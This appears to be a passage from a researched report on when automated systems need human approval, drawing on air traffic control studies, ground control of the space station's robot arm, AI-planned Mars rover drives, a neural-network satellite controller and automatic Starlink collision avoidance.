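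The group could not agree on where the aircraft would go or how high it was. One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming traffic, but others objected that this would suddenly overload them. They considered controlling only the aircraft in front, but could not be sure what those behind would do. If every pilot announced each manoeuvre first, the controllers would receive more messages than they could use. A general warning would have helped little unless they knew the silent aircraft's plans. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

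Dekker and Woods conclude that controllers faced three connected choices: when to step in, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence of a problem and had to restrict many aircraft to be safe. If they waited, they knew more but had less time, so they had to give detailed orders to a few aircraft while the others kept choosing their own routes.

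An automatic alarm does not remove this difficulty, because somebody has to choose its threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before anyone can tell whether the warning matters, and if it is high, people take over a situation that is already getting out of control. Dekker and Woods would prefer a system that reports early that it is having more trouble keeping the process on target. For instance, a spacecraft could report that it was using more and more thruster fuel to hold its position, well before it reached a limit.

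Experience may not teach people when to intervene either. A supervisor who steps in early usually never learns whether the problem would have solved itself. After enough interventions that seem needless, the supervisor may start to wait longer, until a close call leads them to step in early again.

Six people discussed these incidents without a time limit, and no comparison group used management by consent. The study therefore cannot show how often a veto fails or whether approval would do better. It does show that management by exception takes more than watching for an alarm. Signal delay makes the choice even harder. With approval, the machine signals when a decision is needed, but the person still has to judge the proposal.

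### What pilots and space engineers prefer

Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Of the pilots, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some time. Many also found automation too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

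In survey results that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming the system rather than taking over by hand. A distant operator would depend even more on reprogramming.

Such answers help predict which systems pilots will accept, which matters because operators may switch off or work around a system they dislike. The answers do not show which system catches more errors, because pilots cannot report bad proposals they never noticed. The figure for surprises is also hard to interpret, because it covers everything from harmless mode changes to serious losses of control and does not show how often each happened.

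The shift in preference toward a veto under time pressure does not show that a veto works better in those conditions. Olson and Sarter's experiment suggests that hurried pilots are poor at judging proposals. With a veto, they no longer have to answer good proposals, but they still have to spot bad ones in time. This may be acceptable for tasks of low importance.

Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, found a similar mixture of motives when they interviewed five space-robotics professionals in November 2023. Each worked for a different company, most were managers, and one had been a spacecraft operator. The interviewees gave delay as one reason for autonomy. On one mission, signals took an hour or more while operations lasted only a few minutes, so the robot had to work alone. They also cited the number of vehicles, since directly controlling a large fleet would require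 thousands of people.

Other reasons were unrelated to distance. Some participants trusted software over people to act under pressure, and one worried about an operator "grabbing the stick" and using up all the propellant. To increase trust in the system, one company let people abort its spacecraft's operations, even though an abort at the wrong moment could add to the danger. Another gave astronauts a role in a mission that did not need them, so they would feel involved.

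The participants disagreed about the costs of human staff and autonomy. One thought people would keep a role because they are "the cheapest computers that we have", while another objected to training staff for something that rarely happens. Several expected autonomy to cost more at first and save money later. One argued that developing it for a single mission was seldom worth the expense.

One interview participant also gave a good reason for human checks, which was that people on the ground could confirm that what a satellite's sensors detect is really there. This works best if the reviewers have separate information, such as tracking data or an earlier survey. If they see only the satellite's interpretation of its sensor data, a mistake in that interpretation can mislead them too.

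Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are in the industry, and Smith and colleagues recommend talking to more operators. But the abort example shows that a company may add human control mainly to reassure people, and such a control can easily remain in the design even if it makes the mission less safe.

### Better displays, training and fewer requests

Designers can reasonably argue that poor displays caused many of these failures, and Porat and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They asked five experienced drone operators to monitor the health of five simulated drones. At first, the operators could see only one drone at a time and had to compare 13 values for each with a paper checklist. This took about five minutes per drone, and they found most faults late. The researchers then showed all the drones together and marked each value as normal, a warning or a fault.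 The time per drone fell to two minutes, and the operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. They did equally well with ten drones.

The new display did not help operators find the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average, or notice when a drone left its route, which had taken three. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the same five people took part each time. But practice would probably have helped with the other tasks too, so the markings seem to account for most of the improvement. They helped operators see a problem only if designers had programmed the software to look for it.

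The most useful display for approving a command might be a complete list of what the command would change. Before a runway change, for example, the list could show that three altitude limits were about to disappear. This would address the error pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed most often. A simulation of the command, like those described earlier for spacecraft, could produce the list automatically, but the list would omit any effect the simulation's designers had left out.

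Drawing attention to something can also mislead people. Cummings and Mitchell's display highlighted periods when the operator would probably be overloaded. Its predictions for the next five minutes were reliable, but those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable. In the busy sessions, operators treated them all as equally likely. A display that predicts the effects of a command should therefore show how certain each prediction is.

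Olson wants automation to explain both what it is doing and why, so that a pilot can recognise a conflict with their own goals. He describes the Agenda Manager, a system meant to detect such conflicts automatically. It inferred pilots' goals from their words and actions and compared them with the automation's goals. By 2000, it had been only partly successful.

The evidence for training is less direct. Olson recommends letting pilots practise on desktop computers with scenarios that expose the automation's limits, because time in full simulators is scarce and expensive. This seems worthwhile, especially as pilots with some experience had apparently forgotten things they once knew. A single course may not be enough, since people can know a procedure and still fail to recall it when they need it. Dekker and Woods doubt that training could remove the choice between stepping in too early and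 too late, because the situation itself creates that choice.

Olson reports that the second pilot in a crew catches relatively few errors. Both pilots see the same displays and have similar expectations. Two people who each catch half of all bad proposals will together catch 75% if their errors are independent, but only half if they miss the same ones. Turyshev's rule that two people must approve the most dangerous commands would therefore work better if the second person had different information or used a different method to check.

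Drone experiments support reducing the number of requests. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* compared three rates at which software proposed new plans. Rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse, and poor performance was associated with a lack of consensus about when to accept a plan. The results fit Cummings and Mitchell's finding that when operators destroyed a wrong target, it was nearly always in the busier session. In that study, some overloaded operators temporarily concentrated on fewer drones and did better than those who tried to watch all four.

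Letting the software take some actions on its own while requiring approval for others can be risky. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun's group in which operators assigned tasks to drones and planned their routes. The operators performed better when both jobs had the same level of automation, apparently because they were less likely to confuse the two modes. It may therefore be safer to exempt a whole kind of routine action from approval than individual steps within a closely linked procedure.

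How a designer reduces the number of requests also affects how many bad proposals the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for 20 requests, or 30 seconds each. If 15 are harmless and the software can handle them without approval, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each of the other five. In the earlier example, this would raise the share of bad proposals caught from 50% to 78%. Combining the 20 requests into five larger ones would reduce communication delays, but the reviewer would still have only 30 seconds to check each action.

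## Spacecraft plans and movements approved from the ground

Flight controllers on Earth have commanded the International Space Station's robot arm since 2005, and they check each movement before it starts. People write nearly all the plans, so the arm's record is better evidence about delay than about whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. Two Mars rover drives in December 2025 are a closer example of people approving an AI's decisions, because a language model planned the routes and engineers reviewed them.

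### From joysticks to destinations

The arm, Canadarm2, is 17 m long and moves cargo spacecraft, equipment and astronauts. Dextre, a smaller robot with two arms, does finer work such as replacing electronics. Designers expected astronauts to operate both robots from inside the station, but this would have taken too much of the astronauts' time. Currie and Rochlis reported estimates that replacing a single component with Dextre would take 6 to 17 hours because it involves so many separate tasks. Engineers added ground control in 2005, and only ground controllers have operated Dextre since soon after it arrived in 2008.

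Controllers in Houston and near Montreal now handle most of the work. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *Robotics Mission Control Centre*, the crew take over for time-critical manoeuvres, such as catching cargo spacecraft and supporting astronauts on spacewalks.

*Maneuvering Spacewalkers via Ground Control* (Lucier, Chen and Bauer, 2025) explains why ground controllers do not use joysticks to move the arm. An astronaut on board tilts a joystick and holds it there until the arm is in the right place, and software converts the joystick's position into motion almost immediately. This requires an unbroken connection and a very short delay; even half a second each way is too long. A ground controller instead enters a destination, either as an angle for each joint or as a position and orientation for the end of the arm. The arm's computers then carry out the movement, so the delay does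 not affect how smoothly it moves.

Delay matters again if somebody has to stop a movement, because the arm keeps moving until the command arrives. For some kinds of motion, though, the arm can detect that it has left its programmed path and stop by itself.

NASA introduced ground control of the arm cautiously. At first, the arm could carry nothing, turn only one joint at a time and move no more than 1.5 m in an automatic sequence. Controllers had to survey the whole area no more than a day beforehand and check it again on every orbit. They also needed continuous telemetry, plus continuous video when the arm was within 1.5 m of the station. These rules limited the harm a wrong command could do while controllers gained experience. NASA then removed the limits on distance and number of joints, and controllers later moved equipment close to the station.

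### How controllers check each step

Preparing an operation of the station's arm takes nine days to three years, depending on its complexity. Controllers plan the path in a computer model of the station and measure how much room the arm will have. Several certified controllers then verify the result. Three people are on duty for every operation, as flight controllers explain in NASA's podcast episode *Mission Control* (2025). One sends the commands and leads any troubleshooting, another follows the timeline, and the lead controller makes the final independent check of a recovery plan.

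Signal delay adds little to all this. The station's robots executed 6,650 commands on 128 working days in one year, or about 52 a day, according to *Robotics & Space Operations* by MDA, the company that built the arm. Waiting for the result of each command would add only six minutes to a day's work, even with the round trip of about seven seconds given in Currie and Rochlis's older figures.

In the Robotic Refueling Mission, teams on the ground checked procedures in several stages before Dextre carried them out. Between 2011 and 2021, controllers used Dextre to cut wires, remove caps and handle hoses on test hardware outside the station, to learn how robots might refuel satellites. Tomlinson, Gallagher and colleagues describe the preparation in *Lessons for Future In-Space Telerobotic Servicing from Robotic Refueling Mission*. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed the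 procedures with an industrial robot and copies of the tools. They then tested the procedures on a trainer that behaved more like Dextre, and flight controllers turned them into commands for the real robot. Staff in Houston, in Canada and at Goddard reviewed the final version. During operations, about a dozen Goddard engineers watched live video and advised the three controllers.

The reviews still missed some problems. Shortly before Dextre inserted one plug, the team realised that the tool might compress further than planned and touch nearby parts. Working out a different approach caused a delay of about 45 minutes. A seven-second signal round trip is about 0.25 per cent of that time. Approval worked here because Dextre could wait and someone noticed the problem before the movement began.

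Other problems appeared only in orbit. In ground tests, a cut piece of wire always fell to the same place, and engineers designed an adapter assuming it would do so in orbit. Without gravity, the wire behaved differently, and the team had to work around this. More reviewers probably would not have helped, because they would all have relied on the same tests.

Poor pictures also limited what people could judge. The tools in orbit had the same cameras as the copies on the ground, but the images lost quality on the way down, and the team struggled to tell whether a valve's threads were clean. At one stage, another camera sent only one picture every seven seconds, which was enough to judge whether parts lined up but not to see why a hose had moved unexpectedly. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend at least ten pictures a second and warn that a view good enough for a routine task is probably too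 poor for investigating a fault.

Controllers took particular care with steps they could not undo. Dextre would have had almost no chance of recovering a tool that floated away, so each storage holder had a mechanical indicator to show that the tool was secure before Dextre let go.

Engineers also needed a rule for what the arm should do if it lost contact with the ground. Brian Smith, an engineering manager at the Canadian Space Agency, told NASASpaceflight (2020) that losing contact was one of the biggest concerns about ground control. After years of safety meetings, engineers decided to let the arm finish a movement it has begun, with onboard checks to make sure it ends in a safe state. This is reasonable because controllers have already checked the whole path.

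*From Past to Future* (Shepherdson and Prosser, 2025) reports that the robots have completed more than 2,300 operations, with an average of about 116 a year since Dextre's arrival. This is strong evidence that people can routinely approve movements from the ground. It does not show how many accidents approval has prevented, because nobody has run the robots without approval for comparison. The total also excludes plans that reviewers rejected.

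### Moving an astronaut from the ground

NASA has developed a way to steer Canadarm2 from Houston while an astronaut stands on the end of it, a use of ground control in which waiting could endanger someone. Colleagues inside the station normally steer the arm on these spacewalks, but in 2018 and 2019 NASA became increasingly worried that an urgent repair might come up when too few trained people were on board.

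The astronaut on the arm often asks for small adjustments, such as 30 cm to the right. A ground controller enters the direction and distance in a program called the M1 Tool, and a computer model shows where the arm and the astronaut would end up. A second controller checks the entry before the arm moves. In the first simulations, before the tool existed, ground teams were about as accurate as crews on board. Lucier and colleagues report that the tool eliminated errors in commanding motion. The team ran only a handful of these simulations, too few to rule out rare errors.

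The time needed to return an astronaut is a harder problem. After water built up in an astronaut's helmet during a spacewalk, NASA began requiring that anyone on the arm be able to return to the station's structure and get off within 15 minutes. The plan allows about seven minutes for moving the arm and eight for getting off, which leaves no margin. The precautions for ground control slow the return by lowering the speed limit and replacing one large movement with several small ones. If a return takes ten small movements and each needs an extra 30 seconds to enter and check, the astronaut will be five minutes late.

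Losing contact would be worse, so NASA would arrange better satellite coverage and start a risky movement only if contact was forecast to last long enough to finish it. A crew member inside the station would listen in, ready to stop the arm, and someone on board would have basic training in a rescue procedure. The job also takes five ground controllers instead of three, because people in mission control have to follow several conversations and monitor the station as well as move the arm.

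NASA planned to demonstrate the method on a spacewalk in late 2023, with a trained astronaut ready to take over, but gave priority to another task. The demonstration had not taken place by March 2025.

### Pause points in automated scripts

By 2020, the Canadian Space Agency was also testing software that could run a whole sequence on board. Engineers turned two station computers, last used in 2007, into a controller called MAC. An operator writes a script of steps, such as powering up the arm, moving it to a position and gripping a fitting, and MAC carries them out. The same planning program produces both MAC's script and the procedure that ground controllers use, so people can check the plan in a familiar form.

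Normally, a ground controller reads the joint angles after a movement and decides whether the arm has arrived. MAC can make this check itself and then wait for permission to continue. Engineers also planned to add computer vision so that MAC could find a grapple fixture, a fitting the arm can grip, in a camera image and send the estimated position to the ground. The arm would approach only after an operator confirmed the position.

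This would be approval of a machine's proposal in the strict sense, but engineers had not yet tried it when NASASpaceflight described the plan. Three earlier tests covered installing the software, powering up the arm and operating cameras, and moving the arm while people on the ground monitored each step.

Smith expected to remove the pause points gradually, subject to safety reviews. He said Canadarm3, an arm then planned for a station near the Moon, would need a more autonomous system because of the longer delay. The delay alone is a weak reason to remove the pause points, however, because it would add less than two seconds to each pause. Gaps in contact could add far more time, and so could a shortage of people, since Shepherdson and Prosser expect the number of robots to outgrow the supply of highly trained operators.

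It would take many trials to justify removing a pause. If the software finds the fixture correctly 100 times in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 correct results in a row, or more than eight years at 116 operations a year with one such step in each. Simulations could supply more trials, but they would have to reproduce the difficult lighting in orbit. During the Robotic Refueling Mission, shadows at sunrise and sunset sometimes prevented software from recognising visual markers.

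In other station tests, the supervisor was in orbit and the robot was on the ground. In summer 2013, Fong, Bualat and colleagues used the station to begin testing a plan for astronauts near the Moon to operate robots on its far side. This arrangement helps most when the robot needs live supervision, because a reviewer on Earth would usually do just as well with a plan that can wait.

### Automated docking and its manual backup

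A spacecraft can wait for approval during most of its approach to the station, but not at the end. Dorothy Tomayko, a flight controller responsible for visiting spacecraft, told NASA's podcast that the ideal is a fully automated approach with "gateways", where the ground or the crew make sure the spacecraft's next move is safe. A common gateway is the hold point, where the spacecraft keeps its distance until controllers let it continue.

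Controllers check the spacecraft's path, its engines and the sensor data behind its decisions. The crew also watch the spacecraft through the station's cameras, which gives them separate evidence of its position.

From the last gateway, the spacecraft flies to contact on its own. Tomayko explains that people only watch at this stage because the spacecraft is tracking its position to within inches and no delay is acceptable. At an assumed speed of 5 cm/s, it would travel 1.5 m during a 30-second review. Permission to start the final approach therefore has to cover everything up to contact.

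Some cargo spacecraft stop about 8 or 9 m from the station, and an astronaut catches them with the station's robotic arm. Astronauts memorise emergency responses in case something goes wrong while they are out of contact with mission control. Once the arm holds the spacecraft firmly, there is time for approval again, and ground controllers move the spacecraft to its port.

Russian Progress cargo spacecraft have a manual backup called TORU. If the automatic system fails, a cosmonaut on the station steers the approaching spacecraft with two joysticks, using video from a camera on its front. The spacecraft responds to the joysticks in less than one second, but the cosmonaut still has to make small, deliberate corrections to avoid overshooting.

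Cosmonauts first relied on TORU in 1994, when they used it to dock a spacecraft with the Mir station after automatic attempts had failed. They used it again at the International Space Station as recently as 2026. In 1997, a Progress under TORU control hit Mir, damaged one of its modules and caused a loss of air pressure. Cosmonauts docked successfully with the same system before and after the collision, so delay alone cannot explain it. The accident shows that a manual backup can fail even when the operator is close to the spacecraft. An operator on Earth would usually have a longer delay and could lose contact during the approach.

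### Two AI-planned drives on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover has explored Mars since 2021. Human planners normally set its route with waypoints, positions where it takes up new instructions. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude chose the waypoints instead. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

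Claude used high-resolution orbital images and terrain slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave it data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in a programming language made for Mars rovers.

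JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and possible hazards. Engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. JPL sent the commands to Mars only after these checks. Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m in two and a half hours on the second.

The engineers' most informative change was to the route through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Claude had seen the corridor only from above, but the engineers also had ground-level pictures that showed the ripples more clearly, and they divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can end a mission, as it did when the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

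This detail qualifies two statements by JPL. JPL says that Claude used the same imagery as human planners, but the reviewers had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked. JPL also says the route was created "without the input of human route planners", which is true of Claude's draft but not of the route the rover followed. The extra pictures probably made the review more valuable, because a person who saw only orbital images could easily have missed the same ripples. It is unclear whether the change prevented an accident, since the rover might have crossed safely on the original route.

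Claude planned the route on Earth, so human approval added no signal delay, although signals took about 20 minutes to reach Mars. The rover could also stand still safely while the engineers worked. If Claude had run on the rover and needed approval for every ten-metre segment, the second drive would have required 25 round trips of 40 minutes each. Signal travel alone would have added nearly 17 hours, even with unbroken contact.

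A veto during the drive would have been little use. The rover averaged about 1.6 m a minute, so it would have gone about 66 m further between running into trouble and receiving a command to stop. The engineers therefore had to find any serious mistake in the route before they sent it.

But the engineers did not have to approve every turn of the wheels, because the rover's AutoNav software compares possible paths and steers around obstacles between waypoints. The software has only the rover's view of the ground and cannot plan far ahead, so it and the waypoints complement each other. An annotated NASA image shows seven waypoints on the second route, about one every 35 m, and the rover's track stays very close to the plan. AutoNav apparently needed to make few changes, either because Claude had chosen clear ground or because the engineers had corrected the route well.

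The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. If a long run of good drafts led them to approve routes out of habit, as happened in the drone experiments, they would save more time but might stop comparing the route with the ground-level pictures.

Two successful drives are too few to show how reliable this process is. Even if half of all such drives failed, two in a row would succeed a quarter of the time. There was no comparison with unreviewed routes, and neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how long the review took. JPL could test the value of approval without risking the rover by simulating both Claude's unedited routes and the corrected versions on terrain that includes details from ground-level pictures. The comparison would show how often the engineers had removed a real hazard.

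## Decisions taken without approval although the delay is short

Many satellites a few hundred kilometres above Earth act without human approval, although a signal could reach them and return in a few thousandths of a second. The Perseverance rover, on Mars, could stand still while engineers on Earth studied its route. Some of the satellites' decisions happen too quickly for a person to follow, and others are so numerous and routine that reviewing each one would bring little benefit. A faster radio link would not make approval practical in either case.

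### One command every second

An attitude controller is the program that turns a satellite to point its antennas, cameras and solar panels. On 30 October 2025, a neural network did this job in orbit for the first time. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the test on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that two German universities developed. InnoCube orbits at an altitude of 520 km and turns by changing the speed of three small flywheels, called reaction wheels.

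Once a second, the controller received 39 numbers, including the satellite's orientation, rotation and wheel speeds, and set a torque for each wheel. The calculation took 38 milliseconds on a simple microcontroller. The first test was completed within a contact of about nine minutes. Operators commanded a target orientation, and 114 seconds later the satellite was within 1° of it on all three axes. The controller then held it there for more than four minutes.

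A radio signal takes about 3.5 milliseconds to reach a satellite 520 km overhead and return, and less than 20 milliseconds when the satellite is on the horizon. A reviewer would therefore have nearly the full second between commands, but that is too short for anyone to judge three torques. At 30 seconds per review, the 114 commands of the first turn would have taken 57 minutes, and only 18 could have been reviewed during the contact. The commands would also have been out of date by the time they were approved, because the satellite was rotating at about 2.9° a second when the turn began and at that rate would have turned 87° during a single review.

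Nobody approves such commands from a conventional controller either. InnoCube's original controller also runs once a second, but it uses a formula with a few constants that an engineer can check on paper. The neural network is a 105-kilobyte file of learned numbers, and an engineer could not tell from reading them how the satellite will behave. People therefore had to judge the network by how it behaved in tests and limit what it could do.

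Before the controller started, the researchers chose the behaviour that training would reward, uploaded the network and set the target orientation. Shortly before the first test, the team tightened the limits on the wheels and set a maximum rotation of 20° a second on each axis. A separate program, a form of run-time assurance, would switch the controller off if InnoCube broke a limit. The satellite would then tumble without control, which is safe because it has solar panels on all its long sides. An operator would have to reset the system before another test.

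The team also loosened its supervision in stages. At first, it could send commands only during a contact, so operators could follow the test live. Later, it uploaded lists of commands that the satellite carried out unsupervised for up to 15 minutes. The controller then no longer had a human on the loop, although the signal delay had not changed.

In December 2025, the researchers ran two series of turns with each controller. They counted a turn as successful if the satellite stayed within 1° of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

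| Series | Neural network | Original controller | Error limit at which the original controller always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats of one turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
| Different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

The neural network was more precise, but the comparison favored it. Its training rewarded it for pointing the satellite to within 1° of the target, while the original controller only needed to get within 17° for its most demanding job, and engineers had not tuned it for precision. The original controller also moved the satellite more smoothly. When it succeeded in the first series, it took 66 to 74 seconds, compared with 44 to 96 for the neural network. Both relied on gyroscopes alone, so the results show how closely they followed the measured orientation, which may have drifted from the true one.

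The tests also show that a simulation is only a partial guide for people approving a controller. The simulation predicted 36 to 38 seconds for the repeated turn, but some attempts took two and a half times as long. In orbit, the reaction wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a delay the simulation had not included. The network still reached its target, so its training had prepared it for more than the exact conditions it was trained on.

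Thirteen successes in a row are too few to support the conclusion of AlphaGalileo's *World Premiere in Space*, a press release about the first test, that AI can be "reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 20%. The satellite also never broke a safety limit, so the tests did not show whether the automatic shutdown works in orbit.

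The press release also says this kind of control could be vital on distant missions, where people cannot intervene. But a person could not approve each wheel command on InnoCube either. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports a similar test in low orbit, in which a neural network steered a small satellite without human intervention within a single orbit. People had sent the network to the satellite by radio, so it was well within radio range.

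### A manoeuvre every 76 seconds

Operators usually have much more time to avoid a collision in orbit than to turn a satellite. They predict where satellites and debris will be, estimate the uncertainty in each path and calculate the probability of a collision. They often know about a close approach hours or days ahead, which is plenty of time to review a proposed manoeuvre and send an answer. SpaceX nevertheless lets its Starlink internet satellites start avoidance manoeuvres automatically.

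SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator on 1 July that between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026 its older satellites had made 65,137 such manoeuvres and its newer ones 142,015. That is 207,152 in 182 days, or about 1,138 a day, one every 76 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, it would take about 190 hours of work a day.

Reviewing every manoeuvre would occupy eight people at any moment, on average. To keep queues short, SpaceX might want reviewers busy no more than 70% of the time, which would require about 12 on duty day and night. That is roughly 50 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with more than 10,000 satellites could probably afford this, so the number of manoeuvres alone does not explain why nobody approves them.

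The better explanation for acting without approval is that a reviewer would add little. Starlink satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. At Starlink's threshold, almost every manoeuvre will turn out to have been unnecessary, but a reviewer who refused one would save only a little fuel and accept a small risk of losing the satellite. Approval would nearly always be the sensible decision, and people who approve a thousand requests a day are likely to stop reading them.

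The low threshold makes sense for a large fleet because small risks add up. If all 207,152 encounters had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold, ignoring them would have meant a 6% chance of at least one collision in six months. If they had all been just below the industry's usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, which an operator with one satellite might reasonably accept, ignoring them would have led to about 20 expected collisions. The real risk could be between these two figures or above them, depending on how many encounters were more dangerous.

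The European Space Agency (ESA) has given each case much more human attention. In *Automating collision avoidance* (2019), ESA reported that a typical satellite in low orbit received hundreds of alerts a week, of which about two needed hours of detailed study by an analyst. If the risk of collision was above about 1 in 10,000, several teams prepared a manoeuvre, checked that it would not create a new danger and sent the commands. Each satellite needed slightly more than one avoidance manoeuvre a year on average, compared with about 40 for a Starlink satellite.

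ESA could work this way because it had few satellites and acted only on higher risks. At two alerts per satellite per week, analysts for a fleet of 10,000 would have about 2,860 cases a day. Even at one hour per case, reviewing them would take 15 times as much work as the ten-minute reviews above. In 2019, ESA was already developing software to take over part of the job, even though its signals had only a short distance to travel.

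Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reports that Starlink satellites move automatically instead of waiting for the two operators to agree who should move. People at SpaceX still make some decisions about collisions, and the company said in its filing that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in six months. When another satellite has to cross Starlink's orbits, its operator is usually responsible at first for avoiding a collision, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. This lets both operators act without discussing every manoeuvre.

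Negotiating such agreements is a better use of people's time than approving individual manoeuvres. Four satellites belonging to one company, Satellogic, accounted for 5,192 of the manoeuvres. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 865 hours, whereas a few days of negotiation could settle a rule for all of them. The agreement needs the same care as any other advance approval, because a mistake would affect every later encounter.

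For SpaceX, a signal delay of a few milliseconds is irrelevant compared with the waits for other operators' information and for collision screening. Some operators do not provide contact details or predicted paths, and some announce manoeuvres too late for anyone to check them. The US military screens for collisions every eight hours. After a launch, it can take from one day to several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and begin screening them.

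Some predicted paths are also plainly wrong. SpaceX has seen data predicting that satellites in stable, circular orbits would enter the atmosphere. A person would spot this mistake at once, but a simple program that checked whether a path was physically possible would catch it too. The program could pass only the doubtful cases to a person, who would no longer have to review the many routine ones.

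Automatic avoidance does not remove the risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million. He expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027 and more than a million a year by 2030. At that risk, a million manoeuvres would give a 63% chance of at least one collision. Lewis's figure must be rough, since it is higher than the risk at which Starlink satellites start to move, but he is right that small risks add up.

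A human reviewer could do little about this remaining risk. Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says the predictions are highly inaccurate because nobody can forecast how the thin upper atmosphere will slow each satellite. Operators waste fuel on unnecessary maneuvers because they cannot tell a real threat from an error in the data, and a reviewer would have the same problem.

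People have more influence before the satellites are in orbit. Lewis wants companies to keep their constellations at separate altitudes. Sgobba points out that doubling the number of satellites in one region roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might collide. He wants companies to tell regulators how many manoeuvres to expect, and to do so before they receive permission to launch. Regulators could take months to decide whether to give that permission, and their decision could prevent more collisions than checking the manoeuvres one by one.

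### When the pilot has already missed the moment

Waiting for human approval can be impractical even when the person is on board, as with the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. By the time the system takes over, the pilot should already have pulled up, so asking for permission would make little sense.

An aircraft descending at 200 m/s loses 400 m of altitude if the pilot takes two seconds to read a request and press a button. The system could send the request two seconds earlier, but pilots who fly low on purpose would then receive many unnecessary requests.

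The pilots who most need help are also the least likely to answer a request for approval. A pilot who has blacked out during a hard turn cannot approve a rescue, and one who has lost their sense of which way is up may refuse it. The system therefore has to treat a lack of response as a reason to act, whereas an approval requirement would make it wait.

This rule works for the F-16 because an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of flying, while a missing one can kill the pilot. The 13 rescues that Hobbs and Li report are good evidence that the system saves lives, but they don't measure how often it intervenes needlessly or fails to prevent a crash. People approved the system as a whole, after engineers had worked out when it should act and what it should do. The same rule would be much more dangerous for a system that could fire a weapon, because a false alarm could do serious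 harm.

### Blaming the speed of light

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical US early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, that has only seconds to escape an approaching spacecraft or take countermeasures. According to the article, a "massive light-time delay" helps make human control impossible.

The signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel there and back. The other steps the article lists take far longer, because somebody has to notice the threat, work out its path and get approval through the chain of command. Suppose noticing the threat takes 20 seconds, analysis takes one minute, each of two officers takes one minute to approve, and preparing the command takes 20 seconds. These steps take 220 seconds in total, and signal travel adds about 0.1%. Letting the officer on duty decide alone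 would save 60 seconds, and a human would still make the decision.

If the satellite has only seconds to move out of the way, removing human approval will not save it. Suppose its engine can accelerate it at 0.01 m/s². It moves half a metre from its original path in ten seconds and 1.8 km in ten minutes. If a person takes two of those ten minutes to decide, the distance falls to about 1.2 km, while the quarter-second of signal travel reduces it by only about 1.4 m. An earlier warning would therefore help much more than a shorter signal delay, and would also leave time for a person to decide.

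The article's argument about jamming is stronger. If an enemy blocks the radio link, approval may never arrive, and the satellite needs a rule for that case. Because the enemy can choose when to jam, it can paralyse a satellite that does nothing without approval, or trigger the action of one that acts when it receives no answer.

Which action the rule allows therefore matters a great deal. Moving away from another spacecraft uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, but it harms nobody. A countermeasure could start an international crisis, a risk acknowledged in the article. A sensible rule might let the satellite dodge, but never attack, without approval. The article combines evasion and countermeasures in one scenario, which makes the need to delegate look equally strong for both.

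The paper's proposed remedy is more careful than its account of the delay. The US Space Force would define in advance when a satellite may act alone and who is responsible if it makes a mistake. Built-in limits would restrict the satellite's choices. After contact returned, commanders could review a secure record of its decisions, which could help them correct the rules, although they could not undo an attack.

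### How much to hand over

In *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations (op-ed)*, Halliwell argues more broadly for delegating decisions to AI. He is a partner at a firm that invests in space companies and was previously chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES. He says gaps in contact can make a satellite in low orbit wait hours for approval. A satellite that detects a wildfire could report it immediately if it could choose which data to send without approval.

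This is a good argument for letting the satellite decide what to observe, since a false alarm usually wastes only some time and data. An operator who wants to keep human approval for more serious decisions could still shorten the gaps in contact by paying for more ground stations or relay satellites.

Halliwell also says that a mid-size constellation can receive dozens of collision warnings a day, too many for people to evaluate one by one. Starlink's number of warnings would support this claim better. Fifty warnings at ten minutes each would take one person a little over eight hours, about a working day. If each warning needed several hours of analysis, as at ESA, the operator would need a sizeable team. Software could do most of that analysis, and a person could still approve the manoeuvre.

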